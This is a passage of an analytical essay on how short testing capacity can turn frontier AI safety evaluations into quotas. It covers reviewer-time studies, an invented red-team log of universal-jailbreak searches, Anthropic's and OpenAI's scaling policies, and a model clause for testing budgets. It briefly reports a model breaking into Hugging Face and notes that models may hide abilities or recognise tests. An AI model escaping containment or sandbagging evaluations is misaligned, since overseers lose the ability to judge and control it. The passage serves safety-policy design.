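As patent examiners were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of applications they granted rose by 18.6 percentage points, or 10.3 points after accounting for years of experience. Both increases are large compared with the overall grant rate of 68%. The examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The patents they granted after promotion were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. This suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes.

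Less time led to more grants because US law presumes that an invention deserves a patent. An examiner who runs out of time to build a case against an invention has to grant the patent.

The study's main weakness is that promotion changes more than the time allowance. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, but grant rates rose after the earlier promotions too, when supervision stayed the same. Higher pay doesn't seem to be the cause either, because grant rates don't keep climbing when examiners get pay rises that leave their hours unchanged. After reaching GS-14, examiners became stricter over time, and by their ninth year in that grade their grant rate was more than five points below its level just after the promotion. The separate estimate for experience is less certain at the junior grades, because most examiners leave those grades within a year.

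The patent office doesn't have a fixed number of patents to give out, so this evidence doesn't show a quota. Frakes and Wasserman show only that a shorter review can change the verdict. An auditor who finds that an AI company spends less time on each model still has to find out why. The shorter reviews may be just as thorough if a new tool has made the tests faster, but if the hours fell because more models arrived, each verdict depends on how many models are waiting to be tested.

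The auditor can begin by comparing the hours spent on each model with the number of other models waiting at the time. A company could get clearer evidence by randomly assigning half of a set of similar safeguards to 150 hours of attack and the other half to 300, and then comparing how many passed. If it records the hour at which the team found each flaw, it can also work out which safeguards would have passed a shorter test, without running any more tests.

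### Verdicts that change over the working day

Tired or hurried reviewers may also miss things late in the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, looked for this effect in food-safety inspections. Their online supplement lists 5,328 inspections that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second.

Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations on average with each additional inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. If that rate holds all day, the fifth restaurant would get about 12% fewer citations than if it had been inspected first. Inspectors also cited about 5.1% fewer violations on visits that might make them finish late.

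Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting an establishment with worse compliance. One restaurant's result therefore depended partly on another's, even though there was no limit on how many could pass. So even if a verdict would have been different without the other cases, an auditor can't immediately conclude that there was a quota. The reviewer may have carried over a mood or suspicion from the previous case. Hiring more reviewers should help with a shortage of places, but it wouldn't necessarily solve this problem.

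The study measured how many violations inspectors cited, not how many there were. It also relied on ordinary working schedules. An auditor who copies the method should check whether managers give reviewers the hardest cases in the morning, because that would look just like fatigue. A company can prevent this by randomizing the order of each reviewer's cases.

Effects of this size are too small to detect in a handful of model evaluations. Suppose reviewers of flagged conversations take action on 10% of them at the start of the day. An auditor would need roughly 136,000 conversations from each part of the day to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of 3.2%, to about 9.7%. Detecting a 12% fall, to 8.8%, would take about 9,300. A large moderation team could gather that many, but a red team that tests ten models a year could not. The red team could still compare the flaws found in the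 first and last hours of its shifts, since each model gets many shifts of testing.

### A pass rate that stays level

A level pass rate can look reassuring. The NeurIPS chairs mentioned that their 24.52% was "on par with that of previous years" when they argued that their standards had been consistent. But a pass rate depends on the standard and the cases together:

pass rate = share of cases whose quality is above the standard in use

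The acceptance rate will stay at 25% if neither the papers nor the standard changes. It will also stay at 25% if reviewers become stricter to match better papers or more lenient to match worse ones. A quota, under which the organisers accept the best quarter every year, produces the same rate.

A steady pass rate despite a changing caseload is evidence against a fixed number of places. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, so if the conference had accepted the same number of papers each year, its acceptance rate would have fallen by more than half. An auditor should look at the number of passes as well as the rate. A steady number of passes with a changing caseload suggests a fixed number of places, while a steady rate with changing quality suggests a fixed percentage. A changing rate doesn't prove that the standard is fixed, because a team with three places will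 pass 75% of four cases and 50% of six.

Canadian drug approvals show that a steady rate can be hard to interpret. *How safe are new drugs?* compared drugs approved in four five-year periods between 1990 and 2009. The share later withdrawn from the market was about the same in each period, and 4.2% overall. The simplest explanation is that neither the approval process nor the monitoring of drugs on the market had changed. But reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while the number of prescriptions only doubled, so monitoring may have improved.

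The paper suggests that, in that case, the approval process may have become less strict. The opposite is also possible, because if better monitoring turned up no more drugs to withdraw, the approved drugs may have been safer than before. The withdrawal rate fits both explanations, and the paper says that choosing between them would require Health Canada's internal documents.

An auditor can check whether the standard has changed by asking reviewers to judge some old cases again, without telling them which ones are old. If the reviewers reach the same verdicts, the standard probably hasn't changed, and any change in the pass rate comes from the new cases. To do this, an AI company could keep an older model with its original safeguards and resubmit it under a new name.

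This is harder with models than with papers. Red-teamers may recognise an old model from the way it writes. They also have better methods than they did a year ago, so an old safeguard might fail now even though the standard is the same. To check whether better methods explain a failure, the company could have the team use only last year's methods first, and then its current ones. A failure under last year's methods would suggest that the original test was too short or that the team was lucky this time, while a failure only under the new methods would show that attacks have improved.

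### The records an AI developer would need

The studies of papers, drugs, patents and restaurants can't show whether AI safety passes have turned into quotas. In AI, AISI did part of one check, the one on time per case, when it compared models' results at different token budgets. But AISI was studying test scores, and a developer's decision to pass or hold back a model involves more than a score. There is no well-established example of anyone applying the time-per-case check to those decisions, or applying the other four checks to AI safety decisions at all. Developers may have done some of this privately.

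A developer that wanted to allow such an audit would have to keep the right records from the start, because many of them can't be reconstructed later, especially people's reasons for changing a verdict.

| Check | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| Removing the other cases | Every case that qualified for review, including those nobody reviewed; recommendations made before and after any discussion of capacity; the reason for each change; the hour or token count at which each flaw appeared |
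| Bunching before deadlines | The dates on which testing started and ended; the dates of passes, failures and postponements; planned launch dates and every change to them; flaws found after launch |
| Time per case | Staff hours and tokens used on each case; who did the work; how many other cases were open; how managers assigned cases |
| The working day | The reviewer, time and order of each decision; the result of the previous case; how software or managers ordered the queue |
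| Level pass rate | The number of cases and passes as well as the rate; each version of the written standard; verdicts on old cases that reviewers judged again |

Most of this takes little effort, because testing software can record times, tokens and the order of cases automatically. Judging old cases again takes more, because it uses staff time that is already short.

### Eight models in two quarters

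A small invented log shows how much an auditor could learn from such records. A red team has 600 hours of attack time each quarter. Under the company's policy, a model's safeguards pass if the team finds no universal jailbreak in 300 hours. All eight models are dangerous enough to need the test. When the team finds a jailbreak, it uses the rest of the model's hours to look for more. The company holds back models G and H because the team has no hours left.

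| Model | Quarter | Hours of attack | First universal jailbreak | Verdict | Working days from verdict to planned launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 300 | None found | Pass | 12 |
| B | 1 | 300 | After 210 hours | Fail | 9 |
| C | 2 | 150 | None found | Pass | 1 |
| D | 2 | 150 | None found | Pass | 0 |
| E | 2 | 150 | After 90 hours | Fail | 1 |
| F | 2 | 150 | None found | Pass | 0 |
| G | 2 | 0 | Not tested | Held | – |
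| H | 2 | 0 | Not tested | Held | – |

Before running any of the checks, the auditor can see that C, D and F passed without the 300 hours that the policy requires.

Model B is the most informative case when the auditor asks whether a verdict would have been the same without the other models. The team broke B after 210 hours. If B had arrived in the second quarter and the search had gone the same way, the team would have stopped at 150 hours and passed it, so B's verdict depended on how many other models were in the queue. E would have failed in either quarter. G and H would have been tested if they had arrived alone, so there was also a quota on tests.

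The timing also suggests that the launch dates determined when the searches ended. In the first quarter the team finished at least nine working days before launch, and in the second it finished on the last day or the day before. But the team failed model E under the same deadline pressure, so it hadn't stopped refusing models. Six verdicts are too few for the auditor to tell whether the deadline made the team more lenient.

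The time spent on each tested model halved, while the share of tested models that passed rose from one in two to three in four. That increase means nothing by itself, because one different verdict would remove it. The formula for a clean search is more useful. It gives a weak safeguard, with flaws that take 200 hours to find on average, a 47% chance of getting through a 150-hour search with no flaws found, compared with 22% for a 300-hour search.

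The log can't reveal anything about the working day, since it has no times and each verdict took weeks of work.

The pass rate alone would be misleading. One of two models passed in the first quarter and three of six in the second, so the company could truthfully report a rate of 50% in both, even though the team had halved its searches and left two models untested.

The auditor's best next step would be to ask for another 150 hours of attack on each of C, D and F. If all three have safeguards as weak as the one in the formula, the team has a 90% chance of breaking at least one. This would take 450 hours, three-quarters of the team's time next quarter, while G and H are still waiting. Testing only one of the three, chosen at random, would take 150 hours, but the team would have only a 53% chance of breaking an equally weak safeguard.

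## Writing scaling commitments that say what happens when testing falls short

In the invented log, three models passed after 150 hours of attack, although the policy required 300. The policy covered only completed tests, so somebody had to improvise when the testing hours ran out that quarter. Developers can settle this in advance by stating in their scaling commitments how much testing a model needs before a verdict and what happens if it gets less.

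### How Anthropic's policy ran into the limits of testing

Anthropic was the first company to publish a scaling commitment, in September 2023, and it has been unusually open about where its testing fell short. In October 2024 it listed four ways its evaluations had departed from the letter of its own policy. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. In one subject, the tests weren't designed to establish the policy's "scaling buffer", a sixfold safety margin below the threshold. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

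The late tests were probably better than on-time tests would have been, because Anthropic's staff used the delay to improve their elicitation. A deadline with no minimum standard for elicitation gives teams a reason to finish a worse test on time. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which reduced the time pressure but also meant relying on each result for twice as long while models kept improving.

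The scaling buffer, by contrast, failed because Anthropic's methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence, so the company had promised something nobody could measure. A company can count the hours spent attacking a model and the dollars spent on computing, although these are cruder measures.

Version 2.2 of the policy, in force by May 2025, required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below each capability threshold. If it couldn't show this from its tests, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, apply the stronger safeguards, and test again to check that the model didn't need the next level up. To save effort, Anthropic ran this full assessment only on models that were notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements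 in fine-tuning and elicitation. It counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

The rule worked for a while. Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards for relevant models that same month. But when it explained version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which it couldn't tell whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

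More money wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the shortage is of calendar time. If a company releases a stronger model every four months and a study takes a year, the company will have released three stronger models by the time the study finishes. If the study finds that the old model gave novices substantial help with a weapon, its successors probably would too, but a finding that it gave no help is little evidence about them. A policy could therefore treat later models as having crossed a threshold when a slow study finds that an older model did, but not clear them when it finds that the older model didn't.

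### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI, the company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as its own commitment. It moved more demanding security standards, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into the industry recommendations. It also dropped the language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

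In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its protections work. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. GovAI points out that Anthropic has to explain in a Risk Report why it went ahead, even if it thinks the risk across the industry is too high. In the hardest cases, then, Anthropic has moved from treating a threshold as crossed towards disclosing the problem and possibly proceeding.

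Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such disclosure. Its section on misaligned models sets out a chain of claims, including that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and then lists limitations. For example, models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Readers can challenge this reasoning, which they couldn't do if the company reported only that its models had passed, but the limitations still apply after they are published.

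The policy has kept changing. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. As of December 2, 2026, the newest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

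In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, nine months after the company dropped the language about pausing. A company can therefore choose to delay without having promised to. But outsiders have less to hold a company to when a pause is voluntary, because the company can also decide when to end it.

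### OpenAI's framework on four points

Other developers' policies have much in common with Anthropic's. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one shared feature is an intention to test models without underestimating them, which leaves open how much testing is enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one of the more detailed elicitation standards, and the table shows where limited testing capacity could still weaken it.

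| Point | What OpenAI has written | Where short capacity could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Test budget | No figure for tokens, money, staff hours or days | A small test can count as a complete one |
| Elicitation | Approximate everything the expected attacker could extract, using the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best available agent software | Testers may not have time to adapt that software to a new model |
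| Inconclusive results | An internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for more research or more tests of the safeguards | The framework sets no deadline for the extra work and no general rule for treating the model as over the threshold meanwhile |
| Who may waive a test | The advisory group decides whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases; the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release; the board of directors can reverse it | The person who decides on release is also responsible for funding the tests |

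Testing capacity also influenced the design of this framework. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was releasing models more often and so needed tests that could keep pace. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, check the results, but only if somebody asks for them. If a model scores below the warning levels on the automated tests, the advisory group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend nothing further, which means it can pass without a deep dive.

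Outside testing depends even more on the supply of qualified evaluators. If OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing, it promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". If every qualified team is busy, the company can release the model without them and still keep its promise. A firmer clause would specify whether the release must wait until a team is available.

Once a model is over a threshold, the advisory group can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. An inconclusive test of the safeguards should therefore count against release, even though an inconclusive test of the model's abilities may not.

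In practice, OpenAI has been stricter than this text requires. In August 2026, it restricted work on Astra before confirming the Critical rating. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, which gives it a chance to make this response a rule.

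Two later documents from OpenAI suggest what such rules could look like. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026), the September guidelines on safety cases would let each of several senior managers veto a training run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time. This is a complete default rule for a shortage of reviewers' attention, because it specifies the event, the time limit and the result.

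OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections for three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. During research, models train without an internet connection, and a system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Containment limits the damage an untested model could do while evaluators find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, but it can't replace their tests.

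### Standards that depend on competitors

A verdict can also depend on what other companies do. This is easy to confuse with a quota, because in both cases an unchanged model may pass one year and fail the next. An auditor can tell the two apart by asking what would have changed the verdict. If doubling the testing staff would have changed it, testing capacity was the constraint. If staff size would have made no difference but a rival's stronger safeguards would have, the standard was relative to competitors.

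Anthropic's policy has long contained standards of this second kind. GovAI traces them to a narrow exception in the first version, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if competitors adopt stronger ones or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The company also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same. Version 3.4 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

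OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

One reasonable argument for clauses like these is that withholding a dangerous ability from one company's customers may prevent little harm if the ability is already freely available elsewhere. Another is that a matching clause can raise standards. But both kinds of clause use up testing capacity, because someone has to find out how good the rival's safeguards are. A team that spends 100 hours attacking a competitor's model has 100 fewer hours for its own, and a short search that finds no problems could make the competitor's model look safer than it is.

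Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves testing capacity. The EU Code, for instance, exempts signatories from bringing in outside evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. Such rules need a fixed reference point. If a company could skip full testing whenever a model's time horizon was no more than 20% longer than its predecessor's, a series that started at four hours could exceed eight hours by the fourth new model without a full test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone the full assessment.

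### Attaching a budget to the threshold

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has proposed that thresholds take account of inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works. A threshold usually describes something a model can do. But what a model can do depends on how much it may spend, and the model in the eight-hour example was below the threshold at 10 million tokens and above it at 50 million. The threshold should therefore contain both numbers:

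a model has crossed the threshold if its success rate reaches s at any budget up to B

Here s is the success rate that would be dangerous, and B is the most that the attacker in question could spend.

The wording "any budget up to B" matters because some models do worse on one very long attempt than on several short ones. It also lets evaluators stop at B even if the score is still rising, because the policy concerns an attacker who can't spend more. They should still record how fast the score is rising at B, since falling prices may soon let that attacker afford a larger budget.

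For the same reason, B should be in dollars. When token prices halve, $1,000 buys twice as many tokens, but a cap of 50 million tokens stays the same. Evaluators can convert dollars into tokens on the day of the test, so the token budget grows as the model gets cheaper to run. If a new model costs more per token, they should make sure the cap still buys enough tokens to finish the longest tasks. If it doesn't, failures on those tasks show only that an attacker with that budget couldn't afford the attack.

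### Which attacker, and how many hours

A policy has to name an attacker before anyone can choose B. Anthropic came close to doing this when it set a goal of matching everyone in its reward programme at finding jailbreaks. It checked whether it had met that goal by comparing an automated system with reward programmes that had run from April 20 to September 11, 2026. This standard is clearer than "rigorous red-teaming" because it describes a group of people and the work they did. The group may be weaker than some real attackers, and Anthropic set the goal partly to get ahead of more sophisticated ones.

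It is tempting to give the red team the same number of hours as the attacker, but that isn't nearly enough. After a clean search of H hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which the team finds flaws is about 3/H per hour. An attacker who is as good as the team and has h hours could then succeed with a probability of up to

1 − exp(−3h/H)

| Length of the clean search | Highest chance of success it leaves the attacker |
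|---|---|
| The same as the attacker's | 95% |
| 3 times as long | 63% |
| 10 times as long | 26% |
| 30 times as long | 10% |

For an attacker with 80 hours (two weeks of full-time work), the last row requires 2,400 hours of testing. The 600-hour team in the earlier examples would need a year.

Better access can make up for some of this. If seeing the policy wording and live classifier labels let testers find flaws ten times as fast as an outsider, 300 hours of testing would be equivalent to 3,000 and leave the attacker at most an 8% chance. The factor of ten is an assumption that a company would have to check, and the calculation covers only one attacker. Ten attackers working independently could have up to a 55% chance between them, so a company would still need to monitor users after release.

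### Reserving the capacity

Naming a testing budget does not help if six models then share the hours meant for two. The simplest safeguard is to forbid setting a launch date for a model until the company has reserved the hours and money required to test it. Tests are still subject to a quota, but the company learns about a shortage at the start of the quarter, when it can still hire testers or postpone a model. In the log, the conflict became visible only when the hours ran short.

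Capacity can also grow automatically with the work. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and that the company now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the added computing is proportional to each run, starting more runs doesn't dilute the monitoring. Expert time is harder to reserve this way because a company can't hire part of a person for each new run, but it could promise a minimum number of testing hours per model. GovAI similarly suggested that Anthropic commit in its roadmap to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

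A company shouldn't choose which models to test based only on what it expects to find. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company that tested only models that already looked dangerous would repeat that mistake whenever it underestimated a model. It could instead test every model that is above a certain size or more capable than the last fully tested model, and exempt a model from full testing only if it passes a test that takes little capacity and has a record of catching dangerous models.

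### Three defaults for an inconclusive test

Even with reserved capacity, some tests will end without a clear answer. The policy can then require the company to treat the threshold as crossed or delay the decision, or it can allow the company to disclose the uncertainty and proceed.

Treating the threshold as crossed works well when the stronger safeguards already exist. Anthropic found that it could put its protections against biological misuse in place at reasonable cost, so it could accept applying them to a model that turned out not to need them. This default also gives the company a reason to pay for good tests. Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million, the stronger safeguards cost $20 million, and there is a 70% chance that the model is really below the threshold. Testing then costs the company $8 million on average: $2 million for the test, plus a 30% chance of paying $20 million for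 the safeguards. Skipping the test costs $20 million if an untested model counts as over the threshold, and nothing if it counts as below. Looking only at these costs, the company would run the test under the first rule and avoid it under the second.

The same default stops working when nobody knows how to build the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" to meet. Treating a model as over a threshold that requires such security would therefore ban it indefinitely. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A company in that position may also start to interpret unclear results in the model's favour.

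Delay makes sense when a test will finish soon. If a team needs five more days because its login failed, waiting does little harm and will probably produce an answer. When biology results are ambiguous, delay is a poor response, because a year-long study may end with another unclear result about a model that is by then outdated. A clause requiring delay should therefore specify the missing evidence and a date for reviewing the decision.

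Disclosing the testing gap and proceeding avoids delaying the product and lets outsiders criticise the decision. It offers the least protection, because customers and attackers get the model at the same time as the public learns of the gap. It is most defensible when the possible harm is modest or the company can reverse the release, as it can with a model that runs on its own servers but not with published weights.

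These defaults work best in sequence. A company could first apply the stronger safeguards if it has them. It could delay if it lacks them or if the missing tests can finish by a stated date. If that date passes without an answer, it could allow only a limited release with full disclosure. It would be reasonable to rule out even a limited release for harms on the scale of a pandemic.

### A vague clause, rewritten

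Consider a clause of the kind that a company might write about cyberattacks:

> We will rigorously test any model that may have dangerous cyber capabilities, using appropriate elicitation, and will release it only when we are satisfied that the risks are acceptable.

A company could keep this promise with a weekend of testing. A version that survives a busy quarter might read:

> We test for one skilled attacker with 80 hours and $5,000 for computing. In the capability test, the model, with as few safeguards as possible, makes five attempts at each of the ten critical tasks in the annex. Each attempt may cost up to $1,000 at current prices. If the model completes any task, it has crossed the threshold, and people who did not build its safeguards then search for a universal jailbreak for 300 hours. They can see the policy wording and live classifier labels, and we count only hours in which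 their access works. If they find a jailbreak, we repair the safeguards and they start a new 300-hour search. We set no launch date until we have reserved money and hours for both tests, which no other model may use. If the capability test is unfinished or unclear, we treat the threshold as crossed. If the safeguard test is unfinished, we do not release the model, with one exception. If 40 working days have passed since testers first had access, and every jailbreak they found has been repaired, the chief executive may approve access for vetted customers only. Within a week, we publish the hours completed, the tests missing and the reason. Nobody may approve a general release. We may change these numbers if we publish our reasons, but not for a model already in testing.

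The figures are illustrative, and a company worried about governments or large criminal groups would need much bigger ones. Five attempts at $1,000 each use up the attacker's $5,000 on a single target. The 300-hour figure depends on privileged access making testers ten times as fast, so the company would have to publish its evidence for that speedup. If the true factor were three, a search that found nothing would still leave the attacker with up to a 23% chance of success, and the clause would have to require more hours of testing.

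Models C, D and F in the log couldn't have passed under this clause after 150 hours of testing. With 600 hours, the company could have given launch dates to only two of the six models that quarter. The other four would have waited, and the company couldn't have halved the searches to fit them in. The clause doesn't specify which two go first. A company might choose the ones that will bring in the most money, which is acceptable as long as the others wait.

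The clause is also cheap to follow by the standards of frontier AI. Ten tasks with five attempts each cost at most $50,000, and 300 hours at $150 an hour cost $45,000. Building good tasks and finding skilled people would cost more, and each failed search adds another 300 hours.

### A veto for evaluators, or a promise the company can keep

One objection to requiring complete testing before release is that it gives evaluators a veto. They can always think of another test, and some may want to stop the model for reasons unrelated to its results. OpenAI's framework addresses this problem by letting the company's leaders decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so that the group can't "filibuster".

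The danger is real if the required testing is open-ended. It is much smaller when the policy lists the tests and hours in advance, because evaluators who have used their 300 hours can't delay any further. If they find something that needs more work, the policy should let them ask for it, but someone else can decide whether to grant the request. OpenAI's September guidelines allow vetoes by senior managers who are also responsible for the training run. Managers have commercial reasons to use a veto rarely, and evaluators may have too little reason to hesitate before using one. A sensible compromise is to give the decision to a named executive and publish the evaluators' objections.

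GovAI raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that Anthropic had three options when the safeguards in its old policy became too demanding. It could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind less careful rivals. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI prefers the third option, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change on similar grounds. According to GovAI, he stresses how much effort the existing protections took and argues that the highest security standards aren't possible yet.

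This is a strong argument against promising safeguards that one company can't build, but a weaker one against promising tests. A developer can't become secure against every government just by deciding to, but it can decide to spend $50,000 on computing or postpone a launch until a red team has finished. If it can't hire enough testers, it can try to release fewer models. GovAI itself thought that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, including some procedural ones.

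A company that keeps such a promise may lose customers to one that doesn't wait for its red team, and postponing four launches would probably cost far more than the tests. Fixed numbers also go out of date, and Anthropic concluded after its first year that its policy needed more flexibility. The clause therefore lets the company change the numbers between models. A company could use this to lower them gradually, but readers would see each reduction, which they can't when the promise is only to test "rigorously".

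A law requiring the same tests of every developer could remove much of the competitive disadvantage. GovAI wrote in the spring that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, but still rejected a general pause. If such a law let each developer decide how much to test, the one that tested least would still launch first. A law that set hours and budgets, as the clause does, would also have to specify what happens when the regulator's own reviewers run out of time.
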